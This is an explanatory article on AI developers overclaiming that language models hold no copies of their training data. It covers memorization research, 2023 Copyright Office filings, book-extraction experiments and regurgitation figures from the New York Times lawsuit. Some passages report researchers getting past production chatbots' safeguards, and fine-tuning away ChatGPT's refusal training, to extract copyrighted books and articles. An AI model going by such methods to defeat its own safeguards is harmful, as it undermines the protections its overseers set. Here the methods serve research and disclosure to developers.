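# Overclaiming by AI developers in public explanations of how models work

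## What counts as overclaiming, and how models hold what they learn

An overclaim is a public statement that is more confident or broader than the evidence available at the time supported. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) models make many statements in court filings, submissions to regulators, interviews and marketing about what their models contain and how they work. Investors and outside experts also offer explanations. Few listeners can check them. A judge deciding whether a model contains a copy of a novel, or a regulator deciding whether it holds personal data, relies on someone's description of the technology, so a wrong description can determine the outcome.

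Both AI companies and their critics can overclaim, as copyright litigation shows. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) puts the number of pending lawsuits that accuse generative AI of infringement at more than one hundred. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) observes that authors in such suits tend to portray language models as giant copy machines, while technology companies say that the models hold mere "statistical correlations". The same researchers tested 14 models on 200 books, and the results fitted neither account.

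### Lies, simplifications and honest errors

Overclaiming differs from lying because it depends on the evidence for a statement rather than on the speaker's state of mind. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out the most widely accepted definition of lying: a liar states something they believe to be false and intends the hearer to believe it. This excludes people who sincerely say something false and people who mislead by saying something true, which some philosophers call paltering. An executive may sincerely believe an overclaim, and it may even turn out to be true. Overclaiming is a less serious charge than lying and usually easier to establish, because dated research papers show what evidence was available at the time, while there is no such record of what the speaker believed.

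An honest error is a claim that the evidence supported at the time but later work overturned. A simplification leaves out detail without changing the answer to the question the audience has to decide. Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files are in the Computer*, aim for explanations "accurate enough to be honest but abstract enough to be useful", which is a fair standard for anyone who explains AI to outsiders. It is a simplification to tell a school class that a model learns patterns. A developer who tells a court that a model contains only patterns is harder to excuse if the court is deciding whether the model contains a passage from a particular book, because the missing detail is what the parties dispute.

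True statements can mislead an audience. Intemann (2022), in *Understanding the Problem of "Hype"*, gives the example of a 2016 newspaper report on a stem cell trial in stroke patients. The article mentioned that the trial had eighteen participants and tested only for safety, but its headline was that the experiment had helped a patient walk. Readers without training in clinical trials would probably have concluded that the treatment worked. Intemann also argues that exaggeration can't be identified mechanically, because the judgment depends on the communication's purpose. The same is true of overclaims, and reasonable people will classify some of them differently.

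*Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026) describes overclaims as overstating the scope, exclusivity or certainty of a claim. In statements about AI models, the overstatement often comes from a small word such as "only", "never" or "no". Overclaiming is also a matter of degree. *RIGOURATE* (2026), a framework for scoring exaggeration in research papers, grades claims by how far they go beyond their evidence, on the grounds that exaggerated claims are rarely outright false.

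To classify a statement, it helps to ask what exactly the speaker said and to whom, what researchers already knew at the time, what they found later, and whether the claim is true on a narrower reading.

The exact wording of a claim matters because several parts of it can be wrong independently. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) distinguishes a claim's strength, the boundary within which it applies, and its status as possible, supported or demonstrated. It also separates the literal sentence from the broader claim that people take away from a title or press release. Whether a statement was an overclaim depends on what researchers knew when it was made. Later findings show how inaccurate it was, but they don't make it an overclaim if the speaker had no means of knowing. The best defence of a disputed statement is usually its narrower reading. For example, "The model stores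 no copies" is true if a copy means a file with a name and a location, but doubtful if it means text that somebody can extract. The defence is weaker if the audience had no reason to read the statement narrowly.

### Tokens, training and weights

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, reads and writes text in tokens, units that average about three quarters of an English word. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. It does this using a very large set of numbers called weights or parameters. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, a model that anyone can download, has about 70 billion of them.

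Training sets those numbers. The training program feeds in a stretch of text, compares the model's probabilities with the token that came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to raise that token's probability. It repeats this step over trillions of tokens. In Lemley and Cooper's example, a trained model given "The dog barked at the" may assign "cat" a higher probability than "chair" or "moon". To produce text, a program picks one token, appends it and runs the model again. If the program always picks the most probable token, the same prompt should yield the same output each time. If it picks at random in proportion to the probabilities, as chatbots commonly do, the output varies from run to run even though the weights stay the same.

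When a computer stores a novel as a text file, an engineer can point to the particular 1s and 0s that make up the novel. Lemley and Cooper explain that this is generally impossible for a language model, because the information is not stored in one place in the weights. The companies typically do not know where it is either, so they are not concealing it.

Lemley and Cooper defend "store" as the technically correct word for what a model's weights do, since the weights encode measurable information about the training text. The writer Ted Chiang compared ChatGPT to a blurry JPEG of the web, a compressed image that keeps the outlines and loses the detail. Cooper and Grimmelmann accept the comparison but add that the blur is uneven. Most training text leaves only a general impression on the weights, while some passages survive compression exactly or almost exactly.

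### Memorization, extraction and regurgitation

Researchers call that survival "memorization." A model has memorized a piece of training data when someone could, by some means, reconstruct that particular piece from the model's weights, exactly or nearly so. Memorization is a property of the model, while extraction and regurgitation concern its output. Extraction means deliberately getting a model to reproduce memorized text. Regurgitation is broader and includes any output of memorized text, whether or not the user wanted it. Because a model must memorize text during training before it can regurgitate it, Cooper and Grimmelmann call regurgitation a symptom of memorization, not its cause.

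People use "memorization" in different senses, which can cause misunderstanding. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), a survey of the field, defines it as a model's ability to reproduce training sequences given suitable input. Someone who uses that definition and thinks only of ordinary prompts may sincerely deny that a model has memorized text that its weights still encode.

Some scholars doubt that extraction reveals much about a model's weights. In a 2026 paper, Haviv and colleagues compare it to reconstructing a picture from a brain scan. The brain signals may carry information about the picture, but a recognizable image appears only after a separate system builds one. Lemley and Cooper reply that extraction, unlike the brain-scan reconstruction, involves no separate system, because the model under study produces the passage itself. The prompt affects whether the passage comes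 out, but a well-designed test rules out the prompt as its source.

A commercial chatbot has several layers around the model. One filter may reject a prompt before it reaches the model, and another may check the model's answer against a list of protected works and block it. Developers also train models to refuse certain requests. A filter doesn't change the model's weights, so the text it blocks is still in them. Refusals can leave the text there too. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026), a study of methods for making models forget, found that an instruction to refuse withheld the answer but did not remove the probability the model assigned to it. Refusal training does change the weights, but it may not erase what the model learned earlier. In 2024 Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr described an experiment that weakened ChatGPT's training to refuse by using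 OpenAI's public service for fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of data. The altered model then produced pieces of *New York Times* articles from its original training.

Evidence that an AI product does not output a particular text is weak evidence that the underlying model does not contain it.

### Why a long match is evidence and a short one is not

Researchers cannot look up a passage in a model's weights, so they mostly infer memorization from output. In the usual test, as *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes it, they take 100 consecutive tokens of training text, give the model the first 50 and check whether it continues with the other 50. A match must usually be at least 50 tokens long, or roughly 37 words, to count.

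The reason is multiplication. The probability that a model writes a given passage is the probability of its first token, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on to the end:

P(passage) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Suppose the probabilities average 0.3 per token, using the geometric mean (the single value that would give the same product). The chance of the whole 50-token passage is then 0.3⁵⁰, or about 7 in 10²⁷. At 0.99 per token, it is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. The ratio between the two chances is far smaller for a five-word phrase of about seven tokens.

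| Average probability per token | Five-word phrase (about 7 tokens) | 50-token passage (about 37 words) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.02% | 7 in 10²⁷ |
| 0.9 | 48% | 0.5% |
| 0.99 | 93% | 60% |

The figure of 0.3 is realistic, and even generous, for prose that a model has never seen. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 70B on four books that appeared after its training had ended. With quotations from older works removed, the most predictable 50-token passage in each book had a probability between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹, or about 0.29 to 0.38 per token. General knowledge of English, the genre and the author's style produced no higher probabilities than these. When a model gives a passage 0.99 per token, it is drawing on more specific information, and for a long and distinctive passage the plausible source is its presence in the training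 data.

At a probability of 10⁻²¹ and a thousand attempts per second, a 95% chance of seeing the passage once would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. This also answers the objection that a machine which produces enough text will eventually produce any passage. A model can give a passage a probability well above any it gives to unseen prose, so that the passage counts as memorized, but still far too low for anyone to obtain the passage by repeated prompting, so failing to extract a text does not show that it is absent from the weights.

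Short matches are weaker evidence of memorization, because a model can also predict some text it hasn't seen. Cooper and colleagues gave the model OLMo 2 32B the openings of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from later entries, and checked whether its most probable continuation matched the original. With continuations of 10 tokens, the model reproduced 7.54% of the training passages but also 1.84% of the unseen ones, so about a quarter of the apparent memorization could have been ordinary predictability. With 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the second figure came from a single match, to text that probably appeared elsewhere in its training data.

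Researchers who ignore the distinction can overclaim in the opposite direction from the companies. The 2026 paper *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* reported that fine-tuned commercial models could reproduce up to 85–90% of some copyrighted books. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, objects that the measure behind this figure counts matches as short as five words and pools them over 100 attempts at every excerpt. A book of 300 excerpts therefore yields 30,000 outputs. If each token had a probability of 0.3, a particular five-word phrase of seven tokens would turn up about once in 4,600 tries. The prompts also contained detailed summaries of the excerpts, so a model could have assembled some matches from words in the prompt. Cooper has published a competing measure and is not neutral, but results in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* itself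 support the criticism. A model fine-tuned on invented stories still scored 19.4% on *The Handmaid's Tale*, in a test that the paper described as showing "near-zero extraction". Cooper accepts that the paper's longest matches, some of them hundreds of words long, are genuine.

Even a long match does not by itself prove that a model memorized a text, because a chatbot told to repeat a sentence will do so whether or not the sentence was in its training data. Careful studies therefore run the same procedure on text that the model cannot have seen and count only what exceeds that baseline. A match also doesn't show which copy the model learned from. In the 2025 study of books, Cooper and colleagues tested Microsoft's Phi 4, which had not trained on whole copyrighted books, on one such book. It completed only a few passages, including lines from the King James Bible and from a speech by Barack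 Obama, which it could have learned from many other sources.

Researchers infer what a model has retained from its output because they cannot read its contents directly. Interpretability is the field that tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can print out every number in it and follow each multiplication, but it is hard to say what billions of those numbers do together. *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* (2025) describes one partial success, in which Stoehr and colleagues traced part of the memorization in a small model, GPT-Neo 125M, to one component that attends to rare tokens. Other tools, such as sparse autoencoders, sort internal activity into patterns that people can label. None of these methods produces an inventory of what a large model has retained. Because new extraction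 methods keep exposing text that older ones missed, Lemley and Cooper consider it difficult to say with confidence that a model has not memorized a particular piece of its training data.

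## "There is no copy of the training data": the 2023 filings and the book experiments

In August 2023 the US Copyright Office asked the public for comments on generative AI. Google responded that "there is no copy of the training data" in a model, whether "text, images, or other formats". OpenAI wrote that "models do not store copies of the information that they learn from". The Office's May 2025 report, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3*, quotes Google's statement. The Atlantic's *AI's Memorization Crisis* (2026) quotes OpenAI's and attributes similar claims to Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft.

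### What the companies wrote and what it protected

Both sentences rested on the same account of training. OpenAI described weights as "large strings of numbers" that reflect statistical relationships among tokens, and attributed the opposing view to "a common and unfortunate misperception of the technology". Google called a model an encapsulation of "statistical facts". The Decoder's *Meta, Google, OpenAI defend AI's transformative use of copyrighted data* summarizes an example from OpenAI, in which a model that sees many pictures labelled "cup" works out, much as a child does, which visual features make something a cup, without building an internal database of the pictures. Meta filed its letter on 30 October 2023, according to the Copyright Alliance's *Reply Comments* (2023). In The Decoder's summary, Meta also argued that models learn patterns and relationships and do not store copyrighted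 data.

OpenAI and Meta both acknowledged some memorization. OpenAI wrote in a footnote to its reply comments that a language model can "on rare occasions" memorize training data and output a verbatim excerpt, which it called a bug. Meta cited a study that put one model's memorization rate at about one percent. Both companies therefore knew of the research and treated its findings as a minor exception.

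A lot of money depended on the description. Developers copy works when they assemble a training set, and few commenters disputed this. The developers' main defence is fair use, which in US law permits some unlicensed uses after weighing four factors, including the purpose of the use and its effect on the market for the work. The companies call training "transformative", meaning it gives the works a new purpose. That argument is weaker if a model keeps sentences from the works rather than only statistics about language.

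If a model's weights contain a novel, anyone who copies the weights also copies the novel. The U.S. Copyright Office concluded that this could be infringement even by people who had no part in training the model, unless they had a defence such as fair use. Meta was especially exposed because it lets anyone download its Llama models, and one version of Llama 3 had more than six million downloads in a single month. Courts can order the destruction of infringing copies, as they have done with bootleg DVDs, and Cooper and colleagues point out that they could do the same with a model. Its developer might then have to train a replacement from scratch on licensed data. Meta told the Office that no market could ever develop in which developers licensed everything they need. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, warned that copyright liability would "either kill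 or significantly hamper" the development of models.

None of this makes the companies insincere. It does mean that a flat denial was worth more to them than a qualified one.

### What researchers had published by October 2023

Researchers had shown more than two years earlier that language models can retain passages of their training text word for word. For *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues had GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, generate several hundred thousand passages. They picked out 1,800 that showed statistical signs of memorization and checked them against the web and, with help from GPT-2's developers, against its training data. More than 600, about a third, were memorized, including news stories, computer code and people's contact details. Some came from text that appeared in only one training document. The proportion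 doesn't measure how often GPT-2 repeats training text in ordinary output, because the researchers had chosen passages that looked suspicious. The paper's twelve authors included employees of both Google and OpenAI.

In 2022 several of the same researchers published *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, which tested whether models would continue training passages exactly. GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model from the research collective EleutherAI, had memorized at least 1% of its training set. Larger models in the same family memorized more than smaller ones, and models were more likely to memorize passages that were repeated in the training data. Meta cited this study. The U.S. Copyright Office later said that even 1% may not be trivial, because GPT-J's training set held over 200 million documents. The figure was also a minimum, and it came from a model less than a tenth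 the size of the largest Llama 2 model, which Meta had released three months before its filing.

Google's denial also covered images. In January 2023, a group that included several Google researchers had reported that the image generator Stable Diffusion, when given the name "Ann Graham Lotz", produced a picture nearly identical to a portrait in its training set.

In 2020 Adam Roberts and colleagues at Google also used the word "store", in a paper on the ability of language models to "implicitly store and retrieve knowledge". The Office quoted the paper in reply to the companies, but it is weaker evidence than the extraction results, because a model can correctly name Paris as the capital of France without retaining any particular text that says so.

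Later tests showed that Meta's own models of the time had also retained text. Cooper and colleagues tested the Llama 1 models, which Meta released in February 2023, on a quotation from *The Great Gatsby*. Models of every size had memorized it, and the 30-billion-parameter version would complete it exactly in about one of every three attempts. People quote the novel widely online, so the result does not show that Llama 1 had retained the book.

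In 2023, published research had not yet recovered a whole novel from a language model, so the companies could not have been expected to know the extent of memorization. But they could have known that models memorized some of their training data, and that an unqualified "no copy" was therefore hard to support.

### How the Copyright Office weighed the dispute

Rights holders answered the companies' denials with sweeping claims of their own. The National Music Publishers' Association argued that a model becomes "an abstract agglomeration of its training material", which would make every model a derivative of every work it had trained on. Others gave specific evidence. Universal Music cited 500 examples, taken from a lawsuit against Anthropic, of a simple request for a well-known song's lyrics producing a nearly identical copy.

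The U.S. Copyright Office accepted neither general claim. In its view, copying a model's weights can infringe the copyright in a particular song or novel if the model has retained substantial protected expression from that work, but the work's use in training is not enough by itself. The Office reasoned that when a model closely reproduces a training example without being given the words in the prompt, the expression "must exist in some form in the model's weights".

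For something to count as a copy under US law, the work must be fixed in some medium and people must be able to perceive or reproduce it, if necessary "with the aid of a machine or device". The Copyright Office thought that memorized passages meet both conditions, because the weights stay the same once training ends and software can turn them back into text. Weights can contain a copy even though they are strings of numbers, as OpenAI pointed out. A JPEG file is also a list of numbers, wave coefficients that software uses to rebuild a picture.

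"Statistical relationships" can also be "copies", as an example in the Office's report shows. Researchers tested Meta's Llama 3 on "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", a sentence that the linguist Noam Chomsky made up to be grammatical and meaningless. After "Colorless", the model gave "green" a probability of 20%, and it gave each later word more than 90%. The chance that it would finish the sentence correctly from its first word was at least 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 15%. These probabilities are statistical relationships among words, as OpenAI had described them, and together they encode Chomsky's sentence.

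The Office wrote only that there is a "strong argument" that copying such weights implicates the right of reproduction. It issued the report as a pre-publication version. Courts do not have to follow the report, and they have since divided on the question.

### Two experiments on whole books

An author cannot tell from an average rate, such as GPT-J's one percent, whether a model has kept a particular book, which matters because copyright protects particular works. Cooper and colleagues measured this for 200 titles from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that several developers used for training. They chose 14 open-weight models because anyone who runs such a model can see the probability it gives to every token.

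They moved a 100-token window along each book ten characters at a time, which yields about 27,000 overlapping passages for a short novel such as *The Great Gatsby*. They counted a passage as extracted if the model, given the first half, had at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing the second half exactly. Reaching that threshold requires an average probability of about 87% per token. In books that were not in Llama 3.1 70B's training data, even the most predictable passages had a chance of at most 10⁻²¹.

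Most of the models had not memorized most of the books, in whole or in part, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorized nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and George Orwell's *1984*. The researchers then tried to make the model write out the Harry Potter book, using a deterministic method of choosing tokens. They supplied only its opening, "Mr. and Mrs. D.", and kept feeding the model's output back to it. According to The Atlantic, the model produced the entire book except for a few short sentences. The same technique recovered more than 10,000 words, or about two-thirds, of Ta-Nehisi Coates's essay "The Case for Reparations".

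*How much do open-weight LLMs memorize specific books?* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues) shows that the amount retained varies with the model family, the model's size and the book. The measured amount also depends on the test. An exact-match test rejects a passage with a single altered comma, and *How much more extraction risk do we find when we count near-verbatim* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) found significantly more extraction risk when near-exact matches were counted. The results for the 200 books probably understate what the models retain.

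The 14 models were plain text-completion models with no refusal training or filters, so a company could still have replied that its commercial products behave differently. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested that possibility in August and September 2025 on four production models, which companies offer as services with safeguards. They tried thirteen books, eleven of them still under US copyright. They gave each model a short piece of a book's opening, usually a sentence or two, and asked it to continue without supplying any more of the text. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 complied only after the researchers got past the models' safeguards, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the initial request.

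They scored the output by near-verbatim recall, the share of the book's words that appeared in the right order in long, almost exact passages. To count, a passage had to contain at least 100 matching words, more than twice the length researchers usually require, with only small gaps between matching stretches. The results for the first Harry Potter book were as follows.

| Model | Developer | Near-verbatim recall | Longest passage | Cost of the run |
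|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | xAI | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

The procedure also extracted more than 94% of *1984* and of two books in the public domain, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Most experiments recovered 10% of the book or less. The procedure failed on all four models for the 2012 romance *The Duchess War* and for the study's control, a novel published on 31 July 2025, after the developers had finished collecting the models' training data.

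These figures can't be used to rank the companies, because each comes from a single run, generally the one that recovered the most, and the settings differed between models. Ahmed and colleagues also chose mostly books that Llama 3.1 70B was already known to have memorized heavily, so the results can't be assumed to be typical of books in general.

A low percentage can still represent a lot of text. The 4.0% for GPT-4.1 is about 3,200 words, and Grok 3's 1.3% recall of *A Game of Thrones*, a much longer book, is about 3,700 words. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so its result doesn't show whether the later chapters are in the weights.

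The result is awkward for Google's 2023 statement. A Google model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reproduced a passage of more than 9,000 words from a copyrighted novel almost exactly, in a run that cost less than three dollars. The model is newer than the ones Google had in mind in 2023, so the experiment cannot show what those contained. But Google presented its statement as a description of how the technology works, without limiting it to that year's models.

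The researchers told all four developers about their findings on 9 September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. By the end of November, Anthropic had removed the Claude 3.7 Sonnet series from its chat product. When the waiting period ended on 9 December, the procedure still worked on some of the systems.

### Whether a model is too small to hold its training data

Some defenders of the companies compare the size of a model with the size of its training data. Public Knowledge, a group that campaigns on technology policy, told the Copyright Office that Stable Diffusion's weights occupy 4 gigabytes, while the images it trained on occupy about 80,000 gigabytes. It argued that no compression could make the model contain "all that information". This is correct, and the same calculation for a language model gives a similar result.

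The calculation needs a figure for how much a parameter can hold. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris et al., 2025) measured this by training small language models on random strings. Random data has no grammar or facts to learn, so whatever a trained model can predict about it must come from memorization. As the researchers added more strings, the total amount memorized rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits (single 0s or 1s) per parameter.

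For a model with 70 billion parameters, such as Llama 3.1 70B, that gives:

70 billion parameters × 3.6 bits = 252 billion bits ≈ 31.5 gigabytes

Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens. At roughly four characters per token and one byte per character, that is about 60,000 gigabytes of text, nearly 2,000 times the model's capacity. Even if the weights could compress English to one bit per character, about as far as anyone thinks possible, they would hold less than half a percent of the text.

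A single book is tiny by comparison. *The Great Gatsby* has 270,870 characters, or about 2.2 million bits with no compression:

252 billion bits ÷ 2.2 million bits per book ≈ 115,000 books

The first Harry Potter book, with about 80,000 words, would take up less than 0.002% of the capacity.

The figure of 115,000 books is an upper limit that no useful model would approach, because the same weights also have to store grammar, facts, programming languages and everything else the model has learned. Morris and colleagues measured models with up to about 1.5 billion parameters, so applying their results to a model with 70 billion is an extrapolation. But even if the true capacity were a hundred times smaller, there would still be room for more than a thousand novels.

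The argument from size therefore rules out a model that contains its whole training set, but not one that contains *1984*. It would rule out both only if a model spread its capacity evenly across the training data. Llama 3.1 70B would then have less than 0.02 bits for each training token, too little to reproduce any text. But models memorize unevenly, and a few texts take up far more than their share of the capacity.

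People outside the companies' legal departments have made the opposite mistake. In September 2022 Emad Mostaque, then chief executive of Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, said on a podcast that it had compressed 100,000 gigabytes of images into a two-gigabyte file "that can re-create any of those". Stable Diffusion trained on about two billion images, so a two-gigabyte file allows about one byte per image, and a byte can distinguish only 256 possibilities. The model can re-create some of its training images, but not all of them. An independent researcher showed The Atlantic near-exact copies of several dozen.

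### Which reading of "no copy" survives

The companies have a reasonable case on several points. A language model does not contain a familiar kind of database, as Lemley and Cooper confirm, and the companies were entitled to correct the impression that a chatbot looks up documents and pastes from them. Some of their critics still give that impression. The Atlantic describes a language model as "essentially a huge database of contexts" and the tokens most likely to follow them. The same article presents GPT-4.1's paraphrase of *A Game of Thrones* as one of the study's findings, although Ahmed and colleagues had offered that passage as an example of text that is not extraction and had warned against drawing strong conclusions from it.

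Most books cannot be recovered from most models by any method yet tried. Even experts are unsure what counts as a "copy". Mark Lemley, who co-wrote the study of 200 books and has represented Meta and Stability AI in court, told The Atlantic that he was not sure whether a model "contains" a copy of a book or holds "a set of instructions" for making one on request. He and Cooper predict that US courts will find a copy in the weights only where the work is straightforward to extract. Under that test, a company could truthfully say of most books that its model contains no copy.

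Google's sentence can mean several things. It is true if it means that the model contains no file of the training data. It is also true if "the training data" means the entire collection, as the arithmetic above proves. It is false if it means that no work in the training data can be recovered from the weights, and the GPT-2 study had given good reason to doubt that claim two years before Google filed. OpenAI's sentence is likewise true on the first two readings and false on the third.

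Which of these readings is fair depends on the audience. A member of the public might well take "copy" to mean a file. But under the statute that the Copyright Office works with, an object can be a copy whatever technology records the work in it, including technology that did not exist when Congress passed the law, so the absence of an ordinary file does not show that there is no copy. The reading about recoverable works was the one that mattered to the Office, and on that reading both statements were overclaims when the companies made them. OpenAI's own footnote shows that it could have been more accurate. There would be little to object to if the body of its comments had said that models keep no files of their training data but sometimes memorize passages of it.

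Meta's filing is harder to classify. Meta cited a study that had measured memorization alongside its denial, so the Office could check the claim. But it used an average to answer a question about individual works.

None of the three companies appears to have corrected its filing. OpenAI had an opportunity in May 2024, when two of its executives met Copyright Office staff for half an hour about the same inquiry. OpenAI's *Summary of Ex Parte Meeting Regarding Copyright Office Artificial Intelligence Study* (2024) covers the sourcing of training data and the digital imitation of voices. In it, the company neither repeats nor withdraws its statement about storage. A year later, the Office was still quoting Google's sentence as the position of AI companies.

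In July 2026, OpenAI was still telling customers that its models "do not store or retain copies" of their training data. The claim appeared in *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*, a help page that the company had updated days earlier. The page compared ChatGPT to a teacher who has studied a subject and can explain it "without memorizing or reproducing the original materials verbatim". It also listed OpenAI's precautions with personal information, which included removing duplicate content from the training data "to reduce the risk of repeating training data".

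## "A rare bug": the dispute over how often models repeat their training text

AI companies also make the more modest claim that models sometimes repeat their training text, but rarely and by accident. OpenAI took this position in the footnote to its 2023 comments and again in a blog post on 8 January 2024, twelve days after *The New York Times* sued it for copyright infringement. The post called regurgitation "a rare bug". The *Times* and other publishers, who now litigate jointly as News Plaintiffs (2026), quote the phrase in a motion against the company. Meta gave a figure of about one percent. Andreessen Horowitz told the Copyright Office in October 2023 that research had found extremely small rates of memorization (Rijo, *Explaining regurgitation*, 2026).

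The word "bug" is misleading about how memorization happens. A bug is usually a fault that engineers can find and remove, whereas memorization comes from the ordinary training process. Rijo points out that nothing in a model's architecture separates a learned passage from a learned generalization. The word is fair as a description of intent, since no developer wants its chatbot to recite newspaper articles. OpenAI trains its models to refuse such requests and has built a filter to block them.

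"Rare" is harder to assess. A rate needs a denominator, and OpenAI's phrase did not supply one.

### Rare out of what?

Suppose a model trains on a million books of equal length and memorizes a hundred of them in full and nothing from the rest. It has memorized 0.01% of its training data, but for an author whose novel is among the hundred, it has memorized 100% of the book. If customers then hold a billion conversations with the model and it reproduces a passage in a thousand of them, the rate of regurgitation is 0.0001% of conversations. All three figures are accurate for the same model.

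The figures for a real model can differ just as widely. Llama 3.1 70B can store less than half a percent of its training text, yet it memorized nearly all of *1984*.

The share of conversations reveals the least about a model's weights, because it also depends on what customers ask for and on the filters around the model. Roughly:

share of conversations with regurgitation = share that lead towards a memorized text × chance that the model then reproduces it × chance that the filters let it through

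If one conversation in 10,000 leads towards a memorized text, the model reproduces that text half the time, and the filters miss 1% of cases, then memorized text reaches the user in 0.00005% of conversations. Without the filters, the rate would be 0.005%, a hundred times higher, with the same model weights.

### Twenty-four matches in 20 million conversations

The *Times* case has produced the most detailed public figures on regurgitation in ordinary use. The other plaintiffs are the publishers of the *Daily News* and its sister papers, the digital publisher Ziff Davis, the Center for Investigative Reporting and The Intercept. The plaintiffs say that OpenAI infringed more than 10.8 million works in total, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* (2026). On 4 September 2026 the plaintiffs, OpenAI and its partner Microsoft each asked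 Judge Sidney Stein for summary judgment, a ruling on some or all of the claims without a trial.

In OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), the company's lawyers argue that regurgitation is "extremely rare". Their expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations for the publishers' works and found 24 verbatim matches:

24 ÷ 20,000,000 = 0.00012%, or one conversation in about 833,000

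According to the same brief, the publishers' own experts found similar or lower rates: 0.00011% for the *Times* and the *Daily News* group, 0.00002% for Ziff Davis, 0.000008% for the Center for Investigative Reporting and 0.000002% for The Intercept. These rates don't all share a denominator. The Intercept's would amount to less than half a conversation in a sample of 20 million, so it must come from a larger set of logs. The longest verbatim passages that OpenAI mentions were 29 and 43 words long. Researchers usually require at least about 37 words as evidence of memorization, so the 29-word passage would not count.

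OpenAI gives a similar figure in a parallel case brought by book authors. It says that at most 0.00007% of conversations regurgitated the plaintiffs' books, and that the regurgitated passages were typically a few dozen words long, according to MLex's *OpenAI moves for judgment against authors' US copyright claims* (2026).

All these numbers come from one party's briefs, but the publishers' experts were looking for the opposite result and agreed on the order of magnitude, which is strong evidence that the numbers are roughly right. An ordinary user of ChatGPT will almost never receive a verbatim passage from one of these articles, and any that does appear will probably be a sentence or two long.

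A tiny rate can still produce a large count. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Log Jam* reports that Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who supervises the exchange of evidence, put the number of conversations OpenAI has retained in the "tens of billions". At the rate OpenAI's expert found, every ten billion conversations would contain about 12,000 regurgitated passages.

The rate also depends on what the searcher counts. In a November letter opposing an order to hand over the logs, OpenAI (2025) told the court that the publishers' expert had estimated that 0.001% to 0.006% of conversations contained relevant information. That would be 200 to 1,200 conversations in the sample, or 8 to 50 times as many as the 24. The expert made the estimate before the publishers received the sample, and "relevant information" is a broader category than verbatim text.

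A search of chat logs can undercount or overcount memorization. If it looks only for exact matches, it will miss passages that differ from the original by a few words. It will overcount if it includes articles that the user pasted into the conversation or that ChatGPT had just fetched from the web. Rijo notes that text a chatbot has retrieved looks identical to text from its weights.

### The fight over the sample

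The publishers dispute the sample itself, and in July 2026 they asked the court to bar OpenAI from relying on it. They allege that OpenAI went on deleting conversations after a court order to preserve them, and that it deleted or replaced a tenth of the sample's 20 million conversations. They attribute more than a million of the replacements to the deletions and another 731,402 to what OpenAI called a processing error. They also object to the redactions. The first version OpenAI handed over contained 19 billion, and Judge Wang called it "unusable". A later version had fewer, but the publishers say it still hid many of their names and web domains, which made their articles harder to find.

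As a further penalty, the publishers want the court to treat it as established that the logs contain "substantial and systematic" regurgitation. Such a ruling would punish misconduct without measuring how often the models repeat their training text. OpenAI has defended its handling of the logs, citing cost and user privacy. It has also told the court that the other sets of conversations the publishers wanted came from the same data as the sample.

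If the publishers are right that a tenth of the conversations were replaced, two million are missing. Assuming the other 18 million have the rate that OpenAI's expert found, the missing ones would need to have contained about 218 regurgitated passages for the true rate to be ten times higher than the expert's. That would be roughly ninety times the rate in the rest. This is conceivable, since people who delete their conversations are not a random group of users, but the overall rate would still be only 0.0012%.

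OpenAI's filter may also distort the count, because logs from after its introduction would show less regurgitation than the model alone would produce. In March 2026 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million logs from before the filter, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). PPC Land reports that experts on both sides identified 68 alleged regurgitations in 108 million conversations in their opening reports, and 108 million is the sum of the sample and the earlier logs. If it is the same data, the combined rate is about 0.00006%, half the rate for the sample alone. The filter would then explain little of the low rate, which would be mainly due to how few people ask ChatGPT for old news articles.

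News Plaintiffs also allege in the motion that OpenAI searched ChatGPT conversations for their content as part of an internal programme called Project Giraffe, which had gathered 78 million conversations by June 2023. If so, OpenAI had the means to measure how often regurgitation occurred months before it called it rare in its January 2024 post. The search results are redacted in the public version of the motion.

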